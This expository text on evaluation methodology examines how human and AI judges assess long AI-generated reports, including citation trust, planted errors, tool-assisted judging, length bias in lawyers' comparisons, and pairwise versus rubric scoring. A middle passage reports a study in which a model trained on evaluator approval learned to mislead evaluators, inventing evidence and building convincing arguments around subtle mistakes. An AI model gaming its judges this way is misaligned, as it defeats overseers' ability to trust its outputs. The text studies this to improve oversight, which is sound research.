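### One false statement among many

False statements are hard to spot in fluent text, so readers rely on other cues, such as how confident the text sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively models worded their answers. People preferred the more assertive versions, and the wording also skewed their judgements of whether an answer contained errors. They gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences.

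In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) later tested people on pairs of answers where the correct choice was known. They had one model write two answers, mostly five sentences long and sometimes eight, to each of 100 questions. In one answer from each pair, they changed one to three facts, such as a name, date or number, and left the style alone. Three annotators without special expertise compared the pairs. They called a tie 18% of the time, and when they did choose, they picked the unaltered answer 76.8% of the time. Tossing a coin for the ties would have made them right on about 72% of pairs.

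The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers corrected only the obvious errors in the unaltered answers. Even so, annotators missed many of the planted errors in texts of a few sentences. If a 3,000-word report makes 150 factual claims, one of them false, and a judge has time to check ten at random, the judge has about a 7% chance of finding the false one.

If twenty judges each check ten claims, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of them finds the false claim. But typically only one or two will, and the others will outvote them, so the panel's most useful finding is lost. If those judges wrote down which claim is false and where the evidence is, the others could check it.

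### Citations that nobody opens

Readers often seem to trust a citation without opening it. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomized experiment with a representative US sample, links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

Trust of this kind probably affects votes too. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI search systems' answers to their own questions. In about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win, with a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley–Terry model, but the coefficient for irrelevant citations was nearly the same, at 0.273. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have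 won for other reasons. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes the same pattern in votes on literature reviews, where a clear difference in the number of citations was almost decisive.

Trained specialists judge citations better than public voters do. The voters in *SciArena* (2025) were 102 researchers with at least two publications each, who had an hour's training before comparing answers to scientific questions. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it about as much (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered. So the bias in public votes is not inevitable, although the two sites also attracted different questions and standardised their answers differently.

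It is less clear that the researchers were checking sources. Someone who knows a field can often tell from a paper's author and date that it is irrelevant. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons. Other things being equal, voters preferred answers with a wider mix of sources and answers with fewer citations overall. The effects were small, at about 2 and 4 percentage points for a typical difference between answers. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, annotators with doctoral training penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. A reader can see that kind of mismatch on the page, but would have to check the source to notice that a report misstates a real study, as in the heat pump example.

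AI judges in the same analysis could not open the sources, yet a wide mix of citations swayed them 5 to 7.5 points more than it swayed people. A developer who uses such a judge to reward well-sourced reports may reward any that look well sourced, whether or not they are.

### Code and arguments that only look right

Code has its own surface cues, such as comments, which have no effect on what a program does. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment in which programmers received AI-written solutions with or without explanatory comments. The comments affected how closely the programmers' own submissions followed the AI's code, even among experienced programmers.

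The students in the study by Wen and colleagues could run each program, but they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, usually with simple inputs. The researchers then trained a small model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the students' approval. Once the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs that the students approved also rose by 18 points.

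The researchers also trained a model to answer questions about a long passage. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, though the passage alone would take about 15 minutes to read. They accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

These were small models from 2023, and the programming reward was deliberately designed to copy the students' habits. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when training targets the things judges check, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Still, the evaluators failed in a familiar way. The trained model picked out or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments around subtle mistakes in causal reasoning.

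Comparisons of mathematical proofs can fail in the same way. Suppose one proof divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that might be zero, while another handles that case separately. A judge who doesn't notice the gap will think both proofs are complete and may prefer the flawed one because it is shorter and more elegant. A panel of judges with the same training could easily all make the same choice.

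### Tools for AI judges

If judges go wrong because they can't check the responses, one remedy is to give them tools for checking. Findeis and colleagues built an AI judge in which a language model first decides which tools suit the two responses. For factual text, a fact-checking tool splits each response into separate claims and looks each one up on the web. For code and mathematics, the tools run code to test the answer. The model then reads the results and picks a winner. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge decides.

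The table shows the share of pairs on which judges based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the response known to be correct. Judges given the simple prompt only had to choose the better response, while those given the detailed one also had to write their own answer for comparison.

| Pairs and prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers with planted errors, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
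| Factual answers with planted errors, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH problems, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

On the factual answers, the detailed prompt alone gave most of the benefit, and tools added only two points more. Tools helped a lot on programming. Without them the judges did worse than chance, probably because GPT-4 had written all the incorrect solutions and AI judges tend to favour text like their own. Running the programs gave the judges evidence other than style.

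Tools did not always help. On 116 arithmetic word problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and a judge given the detailed prompt but no tools did better than all of them. On easy programming tasks, where ordinary judges were already right more than 97% of the time, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. In nine of 30 failures examined closely on tasks outside the tools' main areas, the judge had used an unsuitable tool, such as a fact-checker on a request that the model should have refused. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

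Giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure brought no notable gain. Current models, which routinely work as agents, would probably need less guidance, but they could still fail as the students did, by running only tests that the faulty code passes.

In the study by Zhuo and colleagues, most AI judges also agreed more often with human voters when given screenshots and logs from running the program. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. InternVL3-78B's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so the screenshots and logs seem to have hurt its judgments more than they helped.

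### Evidence for human judges

People also benefit from help with checking, but the benefit depends heavily on what they see. Jain and colleagues showed different groups of workers different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. Their main test used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of them.

Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than those working alone, because they followed the AI even when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was correct, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong.

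The benefit didn't last into a later round, when the workers had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Training judges to check facts may help as much as giving them an assistant.

Other research is more favourable to explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an AI fact-checker quoted evidence and explained how it bore on the verdict. People who read these explanations were no more likely to follow wrong advice than people who received no explanation. However, the comparison group apparently saw the AI's advice, while the unaided workers at Google DeepMind saw neither advice nor explanations. The paper also warns that quotations taken out of context could be very persuasive.

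The evidence for written critiques is weaker. Jain and colleagues showed one group of workers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, and this group did no better than workers without help. They also cite earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. The experts who gave up their own ratings of computer science reports after reading an AI judge's reasoning did not necessarily become more accurate.

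The safest critique is therefore one that a judge can verify quickly. A judge would have to take "Report A is unreliable" on trust, but could check "Report A cites this study for cold climates, but its second page gives the location as Lisbon" in a minute. Workers in the Google DeepMind study also judged one sentence at a time, so they already knew where to look. Someone comparing two 3,000-word reports first needs help finding what to check.

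### When a preference is the target

One could reply that a preference can't be wrong. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer only as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one, and they point out that only the user knows what the question was for. When three experts reviewed 100 of the votes, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. On this view, much of the remaining disagreement is not error. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are right by definition when the question is what they want.

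The reply is sound for tone, layout, length and level of detail, and for predicting which product people will choose. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example with two home workout plans. All 19 AI judges found one plan more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful, yet they split 11 to 8 over which was better. The judges weighted the same qualities differently, and none had misread anything. A developer can reasonably side with whichever group resembles its users. Seven people who judged a small set of disputed cases showed the same pattern.

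When two AI judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given quality, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because judges tend to choose the response they think is more accurate. But when two judges disagree about accuracy, usually at least one of them has made a mistake, so the disagreement isn't just a difference in preference.

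A useful test is whether the user would choose differently after seeing the error. Someone who picks the confident heat pump report because of its promised 40% saving wants to know what a heat pump would save. If they learn that the study was done in a mild climate and switch to the other report, they had misjudged the evidence when they first voted. If they still prefer the first report because it is easier to read, their vote is still valid.

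The reply is also weaker when the judge is not the user. Paid annotators aren't buying a heat pump themselves, so they have to guess which answer would help someone who is, and they can guess wrong. Some of the people an answer affects also never get to judge it. The owner of the online shop is entitled to prefer the checkout page that looks nicer, but the customer with the gift card is still owed the correct refund.

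## Pairwise comparison against rubric scoring

The usual alternative to comparing reports is to score each one separately against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A rubric for the heat pump reports might require every figure to match its source, so judges would at least have to look at the study that report A misuses. But rubric scores depend on how strict the judge is, and a rubric covers only what its author thought of.

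### How closely the two methods agree on essays

Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring usually agree when applied to the same essays, but how closely varies a lot. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews several studies, with correlations of 0.90 or higher for several sets of school essays and for 60 essays from an intensive English course. The correlation was about 0.66 for argumentative essays by American high school students, and only 0.51 for 35 pieces by learners of English. It was 0.67 and 0.68 for the longer essays in the Louvain researchers' own two studies.

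Random error explains part of the shortfall. The expected correlation between two sets of scores is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the Louvain studies, SSR was 0.82 and the reliability of the rubric scores was 0.94, so the ceiling is about 0.88. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.67 by 0.88 gives 0.76, so the two methods would probably have ranked these essays somewhat differently even without random error. The narrow range of quality also lowers the correlation, just as it lowers SSR.

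Even a high correlation is only modest support for either method, since both may reward a fluent style.

### Long answers in law exams

The essay study with texts closest to research reports comes from a Norwegian university. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) had nine examiners compare 107 law exam answers that already had official grades. The 59 climate law answers were between 1,000 and 3,000 words long, and the 48 tax law answers were about 3,500 to 4,000. One examiner per answer had assigned the official grade, from A to F, using written descriptions of each level.

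SSR was 0.89 for climate law and 0.85 for tax law, though adaptive pairing probably inflated both. The rankings' correlations with the official grades were 0.79 and 0.64. After the course coordinators divided the rankings into grades, 49% of the climate answers and 42% of the tax answers got the same grade as before, and 97% and 92% were within one grade. Even shuffling the same grades at random would put about 57% and 68% of the answers within one grade.

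Six answers moved by two grades or more. Two reviewers regraded them without seeing either grade. In five cases their grades were closer to the official grade, and in the sixth they fell between the two. One of the reviewers had overseen the official grading, so this wasn't a fully independent check. The three answers that had risen to an A were clearly structured but had weak legal reasoning, and the reviewers gave them Cs and Ds.

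Smaller changes followed the same pattern. An expert looked at 26 answers that had gained one grade and found 13 fluent and readable and four the opposite. Of the 25 answers that had lost one grade, the expert found 17 hard to read and none especially fluent. The expert seems to have known whether each answer had gained or lost a grade, and this may have influenced the verdicts.

The examiners often decided too quickly to have read the answers. Two of the climate law examiners typically took 18 to 24 seconds over a pair that would take at least eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The tax law examiners, who had to write a short reason for each choice, had median times of 2 to 22 minutes. Each examiner saw the same answer three or four times, so they didn't always need to reread it in full, but a few seconds is too short for a first reading. The faster panel still had the higher SSR.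 The examiners knew that their choices would not affect any student's grade, and might have read more carefully if grades had been at stake.

### Reliability per hour

A pairwise comparison is usually quicker than a rubric score, but each response needs many comparisons. A fair test therefore compares how reliable each method's scores are after the same total judging time.

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reports the timings from the study in which 15 examiners compared GCSE English essays. Ten of these examiners also marked essays with a simplified mark scheme, placing each essay in one broad level for content and another for technical accuracy without choosing an exact mark within either level. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the scores and the same pupils' marks for a similar essay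 in another exam.

| Method | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker, full mark scheme | 22 | 0.61–0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Three markers, simplified scheme | 23 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Five markers, simplified scheme | 39 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 6 comparisons per essay | 27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 10 comparisons per essay | 46 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
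| About 19 comparisons per essay | 85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Three simplified marks per essay took half as long as ten comparisons per essay and predicted the other mark equally well. The reliabilities are not strictly comparable, because Walland and Benton had to calculate them differently and each method had its own set of essays, but the difference in hours is large. The result fits an earlier analysis of GCSE essays by Benton and Gallacher, who concluded that any advantage of comparison over marking comes from the number of judgements per essay and the statistical model that combines them. Several marks per essay, combined in a similar way, should bring much the same benefit.

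Other studies report better results for comparison. In *Improving Self-Reflection Assessment Practices*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues had eight experienced raters compare 22 medical students' reflections on their clinical work. After 22 minutes of judging per reflection, SSR was 0.55. Scoring each reflection twice with a rubric had taken an estimated 24 minutes and had a reliability of 0.56. Comparison reached 0.70 after 28 minutes per reflection; by the Spearman–Brown formula, rubric scoring would need four raters and 48 minutes to reach the same reliability. In an earlier experiment, *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned judges to one of the two methods for the same 35 texts. Both methods took about as long to produce a stable ranking.

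The result seems to depend on how long a single score takes. Scoring a reflection with a rubric took 12 minutes, and a comparison took five and a half. Since each comparison covers two reflections, the time for one score was enough for about 4.4 comparisons per reflection. A simplified mark for a GCSE essay took about three minutes, which was enough for 1.7 comparisons per essay. Short answers are even quicker to mark. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite the chemistry study by McMahon and Jones, in which five teachers spent 14 hours comparing 154 short answers that would have taken three hours to mark.

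Judges probably spend most of their time on long reports reading them, which both methods require. If reading a report takes 12 minutes and filling in a rubric takes another five, rubric scoring takes about 1.4 times as long per report as comparison. Comparison would save little time unless judges skim.

### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

*JudgmentBench* tested both methods on model responses. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a collection representing work at large law firms, such as drafting a memo on a merger or finding the weaknesses in a motion. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions of the document at each of three quality levels, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and analytical depth.

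The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored all three documents with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. They made 1,530 pairwise choices and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
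|---|---|---|
| Higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first row covers individual judgements. For rubrics, it is the share of pairs in which the same lawyer gave the higher-level document more points, with half credit for ties. The second row compares the intended ranking of the three levels with the ranking produced by pooling all the lawyers' judgements on a task.

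The time advantage is specific to this design. Both methods required three judgements per task because three documents form three pairs, but ten documents would form 45. If each document appeared in 20 comparisons, judging would take about 19 minutes per document at the lawyers' pace, enough time for four rubric scores.

### How 67% becomes 0.908

About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently prefers the higher level 66.9% of the time, the chance that at least nine of the 17 do so is

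$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.669^{k}\,0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93$$

The pooled choices actually put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order. For the rubrics, the same calculation gives about 64% from their 54.2% on individual judgements, and the actual figure was 57%. Pooling therefore turns a 13-percentage-point difference between individual judgements into a much larger one between rankings.

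The rank correlation is coarse because there are only three levels. Without ties, it can take only four values for each task: 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if one neighbouring pair is swapped, −0.5 if the top or bottom level moves to the opposite end, and −1 if the order is reversed. If 24 tasks were ordered correctly and six had one neighbouring pair swapped, the average would be 0.90. A correlation of 0.908 is much easier to reach here than in a ranking of forty essays, where many more pairs have to be in the right order.

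It is also weak evidence about single choices. Yang and colleagues compared each choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers who had judged the same two levels, and the two matched 66.2% of the time. Any two lawyers favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if each independently picked the higher level with a probability of 66.9%. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the documents, so the 55.3% is not an agreement rate in the usual sense. Two lawyers who read the same pair might agree more often, for example because both noticed the same mistake.

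### The longer document

The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so always picking the longer document would have selected the higher level far more often than the lawyers did. Average length rose from intermediate to good to excellent on all 30 tasks, which means 0.908 is also the correlation between the lawyers' pooled ranking and document length.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had seen before, with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was now longer by the same margin. A 900-word intermediate document paired with a 1,500-word excellent one, for example, would grow to about 2,100 words. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

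The researchers split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two rates gives $L = 0.133$, which leaves $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

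The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered to the lawyers. The second assumption is doubtful. If the rewritten memo covered exceptions the short version had left out, it was a better memo, and some of the 66% is due to quality. If the extra words were padding, the rewritten memo was worse, and the true effect of length is larger than the estimate.

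Yang and colleagues point out that longer legal documents may also be better ones, because covering exceptions and details carefully takes space. A lawyer who prefers the longer memo for that reason is not biased. In their data, the size of the length gap barely changed how often the longer document won, which was about 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest.

However, they concede that comparisons may have been faster partly because the lawyers took shortcuts, such as choosing the longer document. In half the comparisons, the documents differed by about 600 words or more. Reading that many words takes about 2.4 minutes, longer than the median comparison, although a lawyer would already know some of the text by the second or third pair. Lawyers also favoured the higher level more often in the slower half of the comparison sessions (71%) than in the faster half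 (65%).

Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or may have cared about qualities the instructions to the model did not cover. They may also have been careless, and the study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Under the model, lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57.0% of the time if length were balanced. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, but Yang and colleagues did not have anyone score the rewritten documents with rubrics, so it is unknown how much of comparison's advantage would remain. The same doubt applies to AI judges. All eight that the researchers tested favoured the higher level more often when comparing than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured it 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% with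 rubrics. It may have been better than the lawyers at recognising quality, or more consistent in preferring longer documents.

### Rubrics that could not tell the documents apart

The rubrics in this study were poorly suited to the test because two documents from different levels got the same number of points on about three-quarters of individual criteria. When the points differed, the better document was only slightly more likely to have the higher number. The excellent document got more points in 14% of comparisons between excellent and intermediate documents, and the intermediate one got more in 10.5%.

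The rubrics had between two and 26 criteria, and one with only two or three is unlikely to distinguish between documents that all answer the question. In five rubrics examined more closely, four-fifths of the criteria matched one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, but most of those criteria were about completeness, which may be another weakness. Under a criterion such as "identifies the change-of-control clause", a memo that mentions the clause gets the same credit as one that explains its consequences.

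Some rubrics also deducted points for errors and irrelevant material. Removing the deductions made little difference when lawyers did the scoring, but when GPT-5.4 did, it raised the share of tasks on which the excellent documents scored above the intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. GPT-5.4 had deducted more points from the better documents, perhaps because longer documents contain more to find fault with.

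In the study, comparisons recovered this particular order better than these rubrics did. A rubric written to separate good answers from excellent ones might do much better. More scoring with the same rubrics wouldn't help much, because it can't make up for a missing criterion.

### Experts on Chinese painting

A study of art allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people judged the same works both ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting each rate 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, the specialists compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

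The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when experts' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Experts agreed more when making comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of quality and type of painting.

But each expert's ranking used about 24 comparisons per painting for each quality, while the rating was a single score with five possible values. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. When the researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs, kappa was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings, so comparisons were still ahead on single judgements.

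That advantage required about 108 hours of comparisons, while the ratings took about seven hours in total. One expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The average ratings of three experts, which took about an hour and a half altogether, correlated at 0.91 with those of all five. Each correlation compares a method with its own five-expert result, so it measures stability, not accuracy. Still, the correlations suggest that adding a few raters can be a better use of time than collecting many comparisons.

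### Reasons, audits and an absolute standard

If a judge using a rubric wrongly marks report A's savings figure as matching its source, anyone can find the error by opening the study. A pairwise vote for report A records only which report won, so it gives readers nothing that specific to check. The judge may have relied on the false figure, liked the clear headings or clicked the wrong report.

A completed rubric also shows a developer what to improve. A model that often fails on citations needs different training from one that buries its conclusions, but both may lose pairwise comparisons equally often. Walland similarly notes that teachers may want to know how an essay earned its score, both to guide their teaching and to decide whether to challenge the mark.

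The scores recorded in a rubric can be misleading, though. Yang and colleagues describe halo effects, in which a judge's overall impression influences the score for each criterion. A judge who likes report A may tick the box for accurate figures without opening the study. The rubric does not prevent this, but it makes it easier to discover afterwards.

Comparisons also provide no absolute standard, which is a problem in law exams, where an examiner has to decide where a pass begins. The tax law coordinator spent nearly ten hours reading answers near the possible grade boundaries, and the results were sensitive to the boundaries chosen. The share of tax answers that lost a grade was 12.5 percentage points higher than the share that gained one. Moving every boundary by two places in the ranking could widen that gap to 25 points or reverse it, with gains exceeding losses by about 6 points.

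One remedy is to combine the two methods. Coertjens and colleagues mention having experts grade two works from the ranking and calculating the other grades from those. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues used a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the 1-to-5 scale, and used comparisons to determine the order. They converted the comparisons into scores with two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by 0.28 points on average without the fixed paintings and by 0.16 with them. For research reports, the fixed points could be a few reports whose citations specialists have checked in full.

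Reasons are harder to add afterwards. A coordinator could read the ranked exam answers and write comments for each student, but Egelandsdal and Færstad object that these comments would not justify the grade, because they would be largely independent of the choices that produced it. An AI-written explanation of why report A beat report B would have the same flaw. It might correctly praise A's headings when the judges chose A because of the 40% saving.

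## Planning a preference collection for long responses

A developer has 40 reports answering the heat pump prompt and wants judges to find the best ones. If each report appears in 20 comparisons, the judges make 40 × 20 / 2 = 400 choices. The time this takes depends mainly on the length of the reports and how thoroughly the judges read them.

No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, allows 30 seconds for each pair of pupils' essays in its guide *How long does it take to assess one class's essays*. Lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two legal documents. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three research reports, or about 16 minutes for each of the three pairs.

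| Time per comparison | Hours for 400 comparisons | Cost at $31 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | $100 |
| 1.92 minutes | 13 | $400 |
| 16 minutes | 107 | $3,300 |

Hwang and colleagues paid their experts an average of $31 an hour, but specialists can cost far more. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they had recruited the lawyer. At those rates, 107 hours would cost about $13,000 or $107,000.

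Only the last row is realistic for long reports, and even 16 minutes is too short for a judge who has read neither report. Ranking three reports lets the judge use each reading in two comparisons. If each report takes 16 minutes, a separate pair takes 32 minutes, and 400 separate pairs take 213 hours. The real total would be lower, because judges don't have to reread all of a report they have seen before.

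### Ranking three reports at a time

Ranking three reports takes less reading than comparing each pair separately, but the three pairwise results from a ranking are not independent. A judge who misses an error in report A will probably rank it above both of the others, so one oversight gives A two wins.

An extension of the Bradley–Terry model treats a ranking of three reports as two choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. For reports of nearly equal quality, each ranking provides as much information as about 2.3 separate comparisons. The 133 rankings behind the 107-hour figure are therefore equivalent to about 310 comparisons. Matching 400 would take about 171 rankings, or 137 hours, which is still well below 213 hours. This estimate is theoretical, though, and *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics* notes that few researchers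 have tested how efficient or reliable rankings are.

The usual software doesn't make this correction. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays* that the simplest and most common version of the model ignores any dependence between judgements. If a developer enters each ranking as three separate results, SSR will be too high. Split-half reliability is safer, because splitting the data by judge keeps all three results from a ranking in the same half.

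The plan also has limited precision. With a quality spread of 1 logit, 20 independent comparisons per report give a standard error of about 0.5 logits, so each report's 95% interval extends about 1 logit either way. That is precise enough to separate the strongest reports from the weakest, but usually not to identify the single best one.

### More prompts for ranking models

If the developer wants to know which of two models writes better reports, forty answers to one prompt are a poor use of 400 comparisons, because one model may write well about heat pumps and badly about other topics.

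Suppose judges would prefer model A's report 56% of the time across all the prompts that matter, but this share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With $N$ prompts and $K$ different judges per prompt, the squared standard error of A's win rate is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is 0.56 and $\tau$ is 0.25. Extra judges shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both.

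| Prompts | Judges per prompt | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 4.5 | 47% to 65% |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | 51% to 61% |

Both designs use 400 comparisons, but only the second shows that A is ahead.

New prompts may also take time to prepare. If a specialist needs an hour to write each prompt and gather its sources, 107 hours is enough for 84 prompts with one judge each, 59 with three, or 29 with ten. The standard errors are 5.4, 4.6 and 5.3 points, respectively, so three judges per prompt is the best of these options.

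*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, results are sometimes more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings for each. The paper simulated comparisons between two models, using seven datasets and preserving the variation in people's ratings. Repeated ratings are valuable when the comparison depends on how much people disagree about each item. A plain win rate doesn't take that disagreement into account, so it benefits more from new prompts.

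The number of judges also matters, because each judge brings the same tastes to every prompt. Suppose judges' leanings towards model A vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If four judges make 100 comparisons each, the standard error is 5.6 points, up from 2.5 if their leanings didn't differ. With forty judges making ten each, it is only 2.9. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking raters' behaviour across items increased the budget needed for a significant result. For one dataset of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

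A developer ranking several models could use fewer comparisons by concentrating on those that are hardest to tell apart. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) tests such methods in simulation but warns that annotators may change their standards as they see better and better models. In pairwise comparisons, this change matters mainly if annotators start looking for different qualities in the responses.

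### More judges for labelling single responses

A developer who needs to know which of two particular reports is better should have several people judge that pair. If each judge has a 70% chance of choosing the report that most such judges would prefer, 400 comparisons can produce the following labels:

| Judges per pair | Pairs labelled | Labels matching the wider preference | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
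| 1 | 400 | 70% | 120 |
| 3 | 133 | 78% | 29 |
| 5 | 80 | 84% | 13 |

The best choice depends on what the labels are for. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs can average out some random errors, so it may learn more from 400 single judgements than from 80 cleaner ones. Repeated judgements make more sense for a test set, where each wrong label marks a good answer as a mistake, or for a decision about one particular report.

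Using a third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same majority label as always using three. If each judge is 70% accurate, two judges disagree on 42% of pairs, so each label takes 2.42 judgements on average and the budget covers 165 pairs instead of 133.

The extra judgements have to come from different people, since asking the same person again mostly measures the same tastes. Even then, the percentages measure agreement with a wider group of similar judges, not accuracy.

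### A pilot that measures quality spread

The developer needs to know how much the forty reports differ in quality before committing to 20 comparisons per report. Jones and Davies advise researchers to do some judging themselves first, to get a feel for the task and find out how long it takes. In a pilot, pairs of judges can then compare the same randomly chosen reports.

Scores from a small pilot tend to exaggerate the spread, but agreement between two judges avoids that problem. The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often they should agree on random pairs:

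| Quality spread (logits) | Expected agreement | Minimum comparisons per report for SSR 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 71 |
| 1.0 | 64% | 22 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 12 |
| 2.0 | 76% | 8 |

These rates assume that judges have to choose a winner. They reflect differences in judges' tastes as well as in the reports' quality.

A pilot with 50 pairs and two judges per pair takes 100 comparisons, or about 27 hours at 16 minutes each. If the judges agree on 64% of pairs, the 95% interval is about 51% to 77%, which covers every row of the table, so the pilot can rule out only extreme cases. It adds little work, though, if the 100 comparisons also count towards the final 400. Agreement near 55% would suggest that 20 comparisons per report is far too few, and the developer might settle for finding the worst reports instead of ranking all forty.

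### Repeats, ties and sessions

Setting aside 40 of the 400 comparisons for repeats would show how consistent the judges are. In each repeat, the same judge sees the same pair several days later with the left and right reports swapped. A judge who clicks on the same side both times has therefore chosen a different report.

Those changes also reveal side preferences. If judges change their minds on 12 of the 40 pairs and have no side preference, they should click left both times on about six pairs and right both times on the other six. Clicking left both times on 11 of the 12 would be strong evidence that they favour the left, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

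Judges should be able to call a tie, since forcing a choice hides the difference between a clear preference and a guess. But the simplest Bradley–Terry model doesn't handle ties. A practical solution is to ask judges who call a tie which report they would pick if they had to. The developer can then fit the usual model to the forced choices and report the ties separately. It also helps to ask whether the judge found the reports equally good or couldn't tell which was better, because the second answer may mean someone needs to check the sources.

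Sixteen judges could make 25 comparisons each, which would take each judge between 7 and 13 hours, depending on how much they reread. Because judges tire, sessions of about 90 minutes, spread over one or two weeks, are safer than two long days. Each judge would then need between five and nine sessions.

### Matching judges to the question

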